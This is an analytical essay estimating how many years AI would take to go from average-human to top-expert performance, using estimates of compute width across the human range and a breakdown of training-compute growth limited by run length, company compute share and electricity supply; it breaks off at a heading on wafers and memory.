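# How long AI would take to cross the human skill range if compute growth slows after 2030

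## How a width in training compute becomes a crossing time

A modern AI model learns by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of examples. Its training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Totals this large are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Two orders of magnitude are a factor of 100, and half an order is a factor of about three.

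Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and AI companies have increased training compute very fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs (the largest of their time) has grown five-fold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, with a 90% interval of four-fold to six-fold. For a wider set of notable models, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses 4.1-fold a year. "Four- to five-fold a year" is a fair summary of these estimates, and many analysts expect that pace to end around 2030.

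One way to measure the effect of a slowdown is to compare how many years the same stretch of progress takes at different rates of growth. Here that stretch is the human range, which runs from the average human's performance at a skill to the top expert's. The crossing time is the number of calendar years between AI matching the average human and AI matching the top expert. Crossing took decades in chess but was faster in image recognition. On ImageNet, a test in which software sorts photographs into categories, AI took over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and then 3 more to reach that of a trained one, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

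Besides using more compute, researchers improve AI by finding better training methods and better data, so a given level of performance takes fewer FLOP than it did the year before. This is called algorithmic progress, though Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" because much of the gain may come from data. To put both sources of improvement on one scale, researchers use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date. If new methods halve the FLOP needed for a result, a training run of the same size has twice the effective compute.

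### From width to years

Let W be the compute width of a skill: the factor by which training compute must grow to carry AI across the human range, written in orders of magnitude. A width of 2 means that the model that matches the top expert needs 100 times the training compute of the model that matched the average person. Let g be the growth factor, the number by which compute multiplies each year. After t years compute has grown by g multiplied by itself t times, or g^t. The crossing ends when that growth equals the width:

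g^t = 10^W

Taking logarithms of both sides gives t × log10(g) = W, and so

**crossing time = W / log10(g)**

The denominator is the yearly growth in orders of magnitude. If W = 2 and g = 4.5, compute grows by log₁₀(4.5) ≈ 0.653 orders of magnitude a year, so two orders of magnitude take 2 / 0.653, or about 3.1 years.

Doubling the width W doubles the crossing time. Doubling the annual growth factor g shortens it, by a great deal when g is close to 1 and by much less when g is large. This is because the yearly gain in orders of magnitude is the logarithm of g, which is zero at g = 1 and flattens at high values. If compute stops growing, AI never crosses the range through compute alone. At two-fold growth the yearly gain is 0.30 orders of magnitude, less than half the gain at 4.5-fold growth.

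Davidson (2023) used the same arithmetic in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Davidson estimated that this would take 4 orders of magnitude more effective compute, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible, and that effective compute would grow by an average of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year before counting any help from AI in AI research. Dividing 4 by 0.5 gives 8 years. The gap across all tasks in the economy can be far wider than the human range at a single skill, because some jobs are much easier to automate than others.

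People who discuss AI forecasts often have in mind a crossing of one to three years for a single skill. The crossing on ImageNet took three years. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* supposes, for illustration, that AI needs two years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its best few researchers. Running the formula backwards converts such times into widths. One year of four-fold annual compute growth is 0.6 orders of magnitude, and three years of five-fold annual growth is 2.1. Anyone who expects a crossing of one to three years at the recent pace therefore implicitly assumes a width of roughly 0.6 to 2.1 orders of magnitude.

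But that is only the crossing time in other units. Checking whether the width is right requires evidence that isn't derived from the number of years.

### Widths guessed from brains and from rank

The easiest source of such evidence is the human brain. People differ in brain size, brain size correlates weakly with test scores, and a bigger brain is loosely like a bigger model. The pseudonymous tickybob (2025) combines these points in the following toy model, from *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?* ("OOM" means order of magnitude).

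- The number of neurons in the cortex varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 to 17%. The model takes 17%.
- Differences in skull volume, a stand-in for neuron count, account for 5 to 15% of the variance in intelligence test scores. The model takes 5%.
- Now suppose neuron count were the only thing that made people differ. To produce the same spread in intelligence, its standard deviation would have to be larger by 1/√0.05, or 4.47 times. That makes 76%.
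- The most extreme of 10 billion people should sit about 6.5 standard deviations above the median. Such a person would have 1 + 0.76 × 6.5, or about 5.9 times, the median "effective neuron count".
- A language model with 6 times the parameters needs about 36 times the compute, because the amount of training data should grow along with the model.

The factor of 36 between the median human and a genius of world-historical rank is about 1.5 orders of magnitude. Taking the other end of both input ranges (10% and 15%) lowers this to about 0.9. The shape of the distribution matters far more than the choice of inputs. One commenter, niplav, pointed out that if the factors behind intelligence multiply instead of adding, the distribution has a long upper tail. With about the same relative spread, that change alone increases the width to around 4 orders. Another commenter, Raphael Roche, objected that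 a model has the same number of parameters before and after training, so most of what separates people probably lies in how their neurons connect.

Other estimates from the brain data are also low. According to Davidson, a 10% bigger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points, which "heroically" extrapolates to 120 points for a brain ten times the size. Such a brain corresponds to 1 or 2 orders of magnitude more training compute, depending on whether training data has to grow with the brain. A gap of 75 points, or five standard deviations, would then need about 0.6 to 1.2 orders of magnitude. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* also puts the compute difference between less and more intelligent people at under one order of magnitude.

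AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives a good reason to distrust this whole family of estimates. It argues that variation between people reveals very little about how hard it is to build something smarter. Harmful mutations arise in every generation and selection takes time to remove them, so people would differ in ability however difficult the brain was to improve on. Similarly, a machine with a broken part runs worse than an intact one of almost the same design, but that difference doesn't show how hard it would be to design a better machine. AI could therefore need much more compute to match a genius than an average person, even if the difference in neurons between them is small.

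Redwood Research bases its estimate on AI models instead. It guesses that each order of magnitude of effective compute can bring three gains at once: a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals, three times as many copies of the model running in parallel, and a 1.25-fold increase in speed. A 20-fold improvement in rank means going from, say, the 1,000th best software engineer to the 50th best. The post is about what happens after AI has matched top humans, but its guess also implies a width for the human range. In a profession of 2 million people, the median has rank 1 million, so reaching first place takes six factors of ten in rank. Each order of magnitude of compute supplies 1.3 of them, so the crossing takes about 4.6 orders of magnitude.

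Redwood Research also offers a version in standard deviations, in which AI gains about 1.2 per order of magnitude. It puts the best of 2 million people roughly 5 standard deviations above the median, which gives a width of 4.2 orders of magnitude. The evidence is modest. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 1.2 standard deviations on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, by 0.5 on the SAT and by 1.9 on a school calculus exam, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models show steps of a similar size on programming and mathematics contests. Redwood Research calls its analysis speculative, with huge error bars. It prefers the rank version near the top of the human range, where past AI progress has been slower than the standard-deviation version would predict.

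In a footnote, Redwood Research also runs the brain-size comparison and gets 3 to 6 standard deviations per order of magnitude. At that rate, five standard deviations take between 0.8 and 1.7 orders of magnitude, close to tickybob's answer. The same post therefore gives a width of about 1 order of magnitude based on brains and more than 4 based on exam results. Redwood Research gives more weight to the exam results. That seems right here, because the question is how much compute AI training takes, but two caveats lower the 4-plus figure. A developer who cared only about quality would use no compute on extra copies or speed, and could cross the range with less. The figure is also in effective compute, so algorithmic progress provides some of it.

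### Human groups on a benchmark scale

The most direct attempt puts people and models on one scale and reads off the crossing dates. It builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number so that models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the expected score rises or falls from there along an S-shaped curve whose steepness differs between benchmarks. The paper fits all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit uses no information about dates or compute, which makes it useful for studying both.

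In March 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* collected published human scores on the same benchmarks, sorted them into groups, and treated each group as another model. Average humans are crowd workers or other non-specialists, skilled generalists are educated people working outside their own field, and domain experts are specialists at PhD level. Top performers are people such as Fields medallists or the best scorers on record. The paper then fits a straight line to the capabilities of the top three models at each date to determine when AI reaches each group's level.

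| Group | Capability | AI reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

Going from average human to top performer takes four years and ten months. The 95% interval for the date of reaching the top performer runs from May 2027 to March 2028. This interval covers only uncertainty about the trend in models and leaves out the considerable uncertainty about where the top performer belongs on the scale.

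Most groups are based on two to four data points. The top-performer group has two. One is a 90% score by the top player on GeoBench, a test of working out where a picture was taken. The other is a 90% score on a set of competition mathematics problems by a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The mathematics score covers all levels of that test, but the scale applies it to the hardest level. These two results alone set the upper end of the human range for "technical and scientific" skill in general. The team baselines are no more reliable. One comes from a contest described in Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, in which about forty strong mathematics undergraduates and specialists, split into eight teams, had four and a half hours to answer 23 questions.

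The width depends heavily on where the human range ends. AI took 29 months to go from average human to domain expert, and in the forecast it takes another 29 to go from domain expert to top performer. If "top expert" means a good PhD-level specialist, the crossing finished in 2025 and the width is half as large.

The lower end depends on which tests are counted. The researchers removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) and HellaSwag (common-sense completions), because these are easy for people and were hard for AI. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above the domain expert, an absurd result that arose because studies mostly give common-sense tests to ordinary people and hard science tests to specialists. Removing the eight is defensible, but the estimate then covers only skills where people and AI find the same things difficult. One reader of the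 post objected that average humans, generalists and experts all still have jobs. The researchers replied that they had compared only accuracy on closed-ended test questions.

The same group has since dropped the single scale. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, written at the end of August 2026, estimates four separate abilities for every model and human group. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, AI has already passed every human group. On abstract puzzles it has probably passed the average human, and the trend reaches domain experts in spring 2027 and top performers in mid-2028. On long practical tasks done with software tools, AI was only just reaching the level of the skilled generalist. So "October 2027" is an average over skills that are at quite different stages. These estimates are shaky, because only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have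 a score, and four of the ten runs of the statistical fit placed the human groups differently. Still, they are a good reason to define the human range one skill at a time.

### Raw compute and effective compute

The benchmark crossing took four years and ten months. At 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, training compute grew by about 3.4 orders in that time, a factor of roughly 2,400. Algorithms also improved during those years, and the 3.4 orders don't include their contribution, so it would be a mistake to conclude that 2,400 times the compute is enough on its own to raise a score from an average human's to a top performer's.

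Ho and colleagues estimate the share of progress due to better methods by comparing models within three generations of Meta's LLaMA. Models in the same generation share a training recipe but differ in size, and a ten-fold increase in training compute raises their capability by about 0.39 units. The best models overall had been gaining 0.55 units a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that about 0.3 of this would have come even with training compute held constant. Better methods therefore supplied slightly more than half of the progress. This means the compute needed to reach a given capability fell six-fold each year, though the three generations differ so much that the range runs from no reduction to 50-fold. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, but this is its writer's own estimate and not an official Epoch AI one.

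At six-fold a year, algorithms contribute about 3.8 orders of magnitude over the benchmark crossing. Adding the 3.4 from compute gives a little over 7. A second estimate doesn't use the dates. The gap between the average human and the top performer is 4 units, which would take about 10 orders at 0.39 units per order. But the extension removed benchmarks and moved the zero point, and the best models' scores rise by about 0.8 units a year on its scale, against 0.55 on the original. Part of that difference may be real acceleration. If all of it comes from a change in the size of the unit, the second estimate falls from 10 orders to about 7.

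The width in effective compute is the whole distance across the human skill range. It equals the amount by which raw compute, the count of FLOP, would have to grow if algorithms didn't improve. The width in raw compute is the growth in FLOP during the crossing, and it is smaller because algorithms improve over the same period. In the benchmark case, the effective width is about 7 orders of magnitude and the raw width is 3.4.

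The calculations that follow measure both the width W and the growth rate g in raw compute, for two reasons. First, shortages of electricity, chips and money directly limit the number of FLOP, but not the quality of the methods. Second, the raw width of an observed crossing can be calculated without estimating algorithmic progress. The benchmark crossing has a raw width of 3.4 orders of magnitude, but its effective width could be anything from about 5 to 12 orders if the true rate of algorithmic progress is anywhere between 2-fold and 50-fold a year.

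Using the same raw width at a slower growth rate assumes that each order of magnitude of raw compute will still be accompanied by as much algorithmic progress as before. If algorithms keep improving at their old speed while compute slows, they cover more of the distance and the formula overstates the crossing time. If they stop improving, compute has to cover the whole effective width and the formula understates the crossing time, by about half in the benchmark case. There is some reason to think that algorithmic progress depends on compute growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that most of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes of method whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If so, some of what looks like algorithmic progress is an effect of scaling up, and raw and effective width can't be cleanly separated.

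The other estimates in this section are in effective compute or assume fixed algorithms, so they must be converted before they can be compared with the 3.4. When compute grows five-fold a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed six-fold a year, raw compute accounts for about 47% of each order of magnitude of growth in effective compute.

| Estimate | Effective width (orders) | Raw width (orders) |
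|---|---|---|
| Neuron counts (tickybob) | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Professional rank (Redwood Research) | 4.2 to 4.6 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Human groups on benchmarks (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab) | about 7 | 3.4 |

None of these estimates is very reliable on its own. The first relies on an analogy with brains that may not hold, the second is a guess backed by a handful of exams, and the upper end of the third depends on two human scores. The conversion also adds uncertainty about algorithmic progress to the first two. But the three estimates are within a factor of five of one another, and the range of 0.6 to 2.1 orders of magnitude implied by one-to-three-year crossings overlaps the lower two.

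The working values of the width W are therefore 1, 2 and 3 orders of magnitude of raw training compute. At 4.5-fold annual growth, crossing them takes about 1.5, 3.1 and 4.6 years. Crossing time is proportional to W, so a width of 6 would take twice as long as a width of 3.

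## What four-to-five-fold growth is made of, and which parts end first

The compute in a training run is the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the length of the run. Their growth factors multiply too, so compute grows more slowly once any of the three levels off. Epoch AI measured all three for models that were among the ten largest of their time, starting in 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of chips 1.41-fold. In orders of magnitude, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest.

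These rates multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI finds in training compute directly, because developers disclose different details about different models. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold. Utilization, the fraction of a chip's top speed that a run achieves, also rose about 1.1-fold a year, but Epoch AI left it out because it had that figure for only 22 models.

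Electricity offers another way to split the total. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the electricity industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI, replaces chips and speed with power and energy efficiency:

training compute = power × computing per unit of energy × run length

The power drawn by the largest runs has grown about 2.2-fold a year. Energy efficiency has improved 1.4-fold a year among the most widely used AI chips and 1.26-fold in a larger, less selective set. For frontier language models since 2020, run length has grown 1.4-fold a year. With the higher efficiency figure, the product is

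2.2 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 4.3

Efficiency would have to improve 1.6-fold a year for the product to match the overall five-fold trend, with the same growth in power and run length. Some of the difference comes from comparing different periods, and some may come from better utilization and less precise arithmetic. Chips do more operations per watt when they store each number in 8 bits instead of 16. EPRI estimates that a switch to 8-bit training over five years could raise yearly efficiency growth from 1.33-fold to 1.52-fold.

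Calculating compute growth from spending gives a similar result. Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5-fold a year and that the price-performance of AI chips, their computing power per dollar after inflation, has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives compute growth of about 5.2-fold a year. Longer runs cost more, so the growth in cost already includes any increase in run length.

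The long-run trend fits GPT-4 fairly well. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. Epoch AI calculated that four-fold yearly growth from there would reach 1 × 10^25 by GPT-4's release in March 2023, and five-fold growth would reach 3 × 10^25. It estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25. The current pace is less certain because developers have disclosed little about their largest models since early 2025.

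Removing one factor from the product assumes that the others stay the same, but EPRI warns that they may not. If chips become more efficient, a company may train a bigger model instead of using less power. If training runs stop getting longer, it may buy more chips or accept slower growth.

### Why runs can't keep getting longer

A longer run gets more training out of the same chips. GPT-4 reportedly trained for 90 to 100 days, and Grok 3 for perhaps 120. But a company that wants the best model by a certain date has a reason not to start too early. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates how long such a run should be.

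Suppose chips and training methods together improve at a continuous rate r per year. A run that starts at time S and ends at time T has effective compute per dollar proportional to

e^(rS) × (T − S)

If the company waits, the first term rises because the company gets better chips and methods, and the second falls because less time is left to train. The product is largest when the length of the run, T − S, equals 1/r. If a run is longer than that, each day of delay gains more from better technology than it loses in training time, so a rival could start later, finish on the same day and have the better model.

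Epoch AI has since updated the inputs to 1.35-fold yearly growth in price-performance, a continuous rate of 0.30, and three-fold yearly algorithmic progress, a rate of 1.10. These rates add up to 1.40, so the best length for a training run is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If run length grows 1.4-fold a year, frontier models reach this limit in May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

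The limit on how long a training run is worth continuing depends mostly on algorithmic progress. In the 2022 calculation, the limit was 3.6 years with hardware improvement alone. The six-fold yearly gain implied by Ho and colleagues' benchmark study would cut it to 5.7 months, which run lengths on the same trend would have reached in early 2026. If algorithms improved only two-fold a year, the limit would be about 12 months. Slower algorithmic progress would make somewhat longer runs worthwhile, but an increase from 8.6 to 12 months is only one more year of run-length growth at the old rate.

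A growing budget would give a company another reason to wait if it had to commit to its chips at the start, and the 2022 growth rates would then limit a run to 6.5 months. Epoch AI leaves out this reason in its newer estimate because it thinks developers can add chips during a run. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the company adds chips as its budget grows but keeps the methods it started with, which gives a limit of 10.2 months at the 2022 growth rates.

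In practice, run length may level off earlier and more gradually, because competing developers release new models every few months and a company halfway through a nine-month run has nothing new to sell. EPRI expects run length to grow only 10 to 20% a year through 2030. At 15% a year, runs would last about 200 days by 2030.

Whichever limit applies, longer training runs can't add much more compute. Extending a run from 100 days to 8.6 months multiplies its compute by 2.6, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. Training compute now grows that much in about seven months.

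Companies could make up for the loss by building larger clusters faster, and there is some sign that they are. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of leading AI supercomputers had been growing 2.5-fold a year, but since August 2024 the record for the largest single AI data center has doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. With run length fixed, that would still fall well short of five-fold growth unless companies spread runs over several sites.

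### The share of a company's compute that goes to training

AI companies also need chips for experiments and for running finished models for customers (inference). In principle, they could move many of these chips to the largest training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

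Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of those companies' final runs from the FLOP involved, an assumed utilization and an assumed rental price per chip. By this estimate, final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Their share of the FLOP is probably higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

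If OpenAI had spent its whole R&D budget on final training runs, it could have done about ten times as much final training. A company can make this gain only once, and going that far would mean giving up the experiments it uses to decide what to train. The gain also partly overlaps with the gain from longer runs. A run that uses a quarter of a company's chips takes 19% of its compute for the year if it lasts nine months, and 25% if it lasts twelve.

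Epoch AI expects that companies could keep training compute growing five-fold a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their R&D compute. It based this on spending figures up to mid-2025, and at the time put the growth of OpenAI's compute stock at 2.2-fold a year. With the stock growing at that rate, training's share would have to rise 2.3-fold a year for training compute to grow five-fold. Starting from a tenth, the share would reach 23% after one year and 52% after two, and would pass 100% in the third, so the estimate of one to two years looks about right.

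But the 2.2-fold figure comes from OpenAI's spending, so it understates the growth in computing power, because each dollar buys more computing every year. Later disclosures show that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If a company's total compute grows four-fold a year, it needs to raise the share used for training by only 25% a year for training compute to grow five-fold, and it can keep doing so for much longer. If growth in total compute later falls to 2.5-fold, the training share has to double every year to maintain five-fold growth, and a share that starts at 10% reaches 80% in three years.

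There is no sign that OpenAI has begun to use this room. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that R&D took a larger share of OpenAI's compute than inference in 2024, and that the two were about even in 2025. The share used to serve customers has therefore grown.

### The companies' share of the world's compute

A company's compute can grow faster than the world's as long as it can take over chips from other users or get a larger share of new chips than it has of existing ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimate includes chips they rent, since they own very few.

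The estimate counts chips in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a standard Nvidia AI chip. The figure for OpenAI is the best supported. The company disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents from that capacity and assumptions about which chips were using it. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16 billion by plausible hourly prices and got a similar number.

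Epoch AI had to rely on weaker evidence for Anthropic. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and press reports put its cloud bill at just over 40% of OpenAI's. One Amazon campus in Indiana held about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic. Epoch AI concluded that the company had at least a million H100-equivalents in total.

The world total comes from chip sales, which had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because new chips take time to install, only about 16 million were running if the delay is three months, or 12 million if it is six. The two companies' combined 2.7 million is 17% of the 16 million or 23% of the 12 million.

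In September, Epoch AI raised its central estimate for Anthropic to 1.19 million, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. Its estimate for OpenAI stayed at about 1.74 million, with an interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Together the two companies account for 18% of the 16-million total. The five largest developers, which also include Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, account for 6.1 million, or 38%. Much of the rest serves smaller AI developers, cloud customers and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

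Epoch AI illustrates how quickly the room could run out. Suppose the top two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year, as OpenAI has done, while the world's stock triples, as it did in 2025. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 a year:

| Years from the start | Share of world compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 63% |
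| 5 | 84% |

The two companies' share passes 80% after 4.8 years and would reach 100% after 5.6, when they would be using every AI chip in the world. Epoch AI calls this illustration naive, and the result is sensitive to the growth rates. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that world compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If world capacity kept growing at that rate and the two companies still quadrupled theirs each year, they would pass 80% in 3.2 years. If the five largest developers started with a combined 38% and grew four-fold a year while world capacity grew three-fold, they would reach 100% in 3.4 years.

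Companies probably can't get close to 100% of the world's compute, though. Long-term contracts tie up much of the other compute, and Google and Meta need much of theirs for their main businesses. Companies do rent some of it to each other. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which raised Anthropic's share without requiring any new chips.

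Once the leading companies have as large a share of the world's compute as they can get, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. That total tripled in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly six-fold in 2023. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate, so its growth should slow from three-fold a year toward 2.5-fold. Sales growth may have slowed further, although Epoch AI says the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

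### Growth with each source removed

Removing the sources of growth in the order in which they are likely to run out gives the following.

| What has stopped | Yearly growth factor | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (trend since 2020) | 5 | 0.70 |
| Longer runs, while a rising training share makes up for them | 5 | 0.70 |
| The rise in the training share as well | 3.6 to 4 | 0.55 to 0.60 |
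| The rise in the companies' share of world compute as well | 2.5 to 3 | 0.40 to 0.48 |
| Growth in the power supplied to AI chips as well | 1.26 to 1.4 | 0.10 to 0.15 |

The 3.6 in the third row is the five-fold trend divided by 1.4 to remove the growth in run length. The 4 is the growth of OpenAI's total compute. Its training runs would grow at the same rate if they always used the same share of its chips for the same length of time. The fourth row is the growth of world compute. In the last row, newer chips replace older ones but total electricity use stays constant, so compute grows only through better energy efficiency.

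One-time gains could keep training compute growing five-fold a year only until sometime between late 2028 and mid-2031, even if world chip production kept growing at its recent pace. Spending all R&D compute on final runs would give a factor of ten, which already includes the effect of longer runs. Going from 20% of the world's compute to all of it would give another factor of five, for a total of 50-fold, or 1.7 orders of magnitude. When world compute grows 2.5-fold a year, five-fold growth in training compute uses up 0.30 orders of magnitude of these gains each year. Counting from the end of 2025, they would last less than six years, or less than three if companies could use only half of them.

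Production may not keep that pace either. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), investment in the largest training cluster grows about three-fold a year until 2030 and then 20% a year, because power and chips become scarce. Price-performance grows about 1.3-fold a year throughout. If training runs stay the same length, training compute would grow about 1.6-fold a year after 2030 (1.2 × 1.3).

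## Electricity and chip supply

In the long run, growth in training compute depends on how fast the world adds AI chips and the electricity to run them. The industry measures both in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, slightly more than the city of San Diego uses on average.

### From gigawatts to FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, is an example of how power translates into training compute. Meta trained it for 72 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each H100 draws 700 watts by itself and 1,700 watts with networking, supporting processors and cooling included, according to Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* The cluster therefore needed 27 megawatts. An H100 can do about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 16,000 of them at top speed would do 10^26 FLOP in 72 days. Training Llama took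 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the chips averaged about 40% of their top speed.

By the same figures, one gigawatt of power can run about 590,000 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, they would do 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, which is four times the training compute of Grok 4.

Epoch AI expected a training run in 2030 to need 24 times less power for its size than Llama's did. More efficient chips would reduce the power by a factor of four, 8-bit arithmetic by two, and longer runs by three. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times the size of Llama's, so it would need about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts.

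Epoch AI concluded that a run of this size would probably be feasible by 2030, and that electricity was likely to be the first limit and chip production the second. It estimated that a single campus could get 1 to 5 gigawatts, enough for 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. A company could get more by spreading a run over data centers in several parts of the United States. Epoch AI estimated how much as follows:

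- US data centers of all kinds had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts. At 15% growth a year, that would reach 90 gigawatts by 2030.
- Uses other than AI would need 60 of the 90, which leaves 30 for AI.
- The largest company might have a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one training run. That makes about 8 gigawatts.

Epoch AI estimated that a training run spread across several sites could draw 2 to 45 gigawatts, given the uncertainty in each step of the estimate. That is enough power for 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP. Epoch AI thought companies could build fast enough data links between the sites for such a run. Its median estimate for chips was that a single run could use 100 million H100-equivalents (range 20 million to 400 million) and reach 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

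A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 would be a slowdown. It would be 400 times the size of Grok 4's run in 2025, which requires only 3.3-fold growth a year. Five-fold growth a year would lead to 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP, which is more than the median estimate for chips and near the top of the range for power. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, which is about four-fold growth a year.

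Epoch AI and EPRI later forecast that the largest training run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. They extrapolated the growth in training compute, chip efficiency and run length, which together imply that power demand will grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. They didn't model whether anyone could supply that much power, so the range is best read as a forecast of how much power AI companies will want. They warn that the upper end in particular may not be feasible.

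### Electricity in late 2026

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that US data centers would have 30 gigawatts of power for AI by 2030 has turned out much too low. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the world's AI data centers had reached about 30 gigawatts by the last quarter of 2025. The chip analyst Dylan Patel says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026) that over 70% of AI data centers are in the United States, which would be about 21 gigawatts. Patel expected the country to add roughly 20 more during 2026. On those figures, the US passed 30 gigawatts about four years earlier than estimated.

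Some data center campuses now have more than a gigawatt of power. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest, with 1,246 megawatts for its computing hardware. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic, had 1,037 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. Colossus 2 holds the equivalent of almost 1.5 million H100s. If SpaceXAI used the whole campus for one training run at 40% of peak speed, it could do about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, ten times the compute used to train Grok 4.

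The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Current construction points to a slower pace. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts when it is complete in the second quarter of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Going from 1,246 to 2,263 megawatts in about 18 months is growth of only 1.5-fold a year. But Epoch AI lists only sites where construction has started, so a larger one could still appear.

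Two campuses of Fairwater's size could power a 4-gigawatt training run, the low end of the forecast for 2030. A company would need to train across both, which Google DeepMind has done with separate campuses. The company would also need capacity for its other work. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and, according to Epoch AI, expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, a 4-gigawatt run would use a third of OpenAI's capacity.

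The main difficulty is connecting large sites to the grid. Epoch AI found in 2024 that new US power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection, transmission lines took about ten years, and transformers took up to two. Companies increasingly avoid the wait by generating electricity on site. Patel expects about half of the capacity added at the end of the decade to have its own generation. Only three companies make the most efficient gas turbines, but data centers also use converted aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries. SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, tracks 16 makers of gas-powered equipment and counts hundreds of gigawatts in orders from data centers.

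The existing grid also has spare capacity for most of the year, because utilities build it to meet demand on the hottest days. Patel estimates that about 20% of the US grid, or 200 gigawatts, could serve data centers if there were enough batteries and backup plants to cover the few hours of peak demand. This would require regulatory changes that Patel admits are not easy.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

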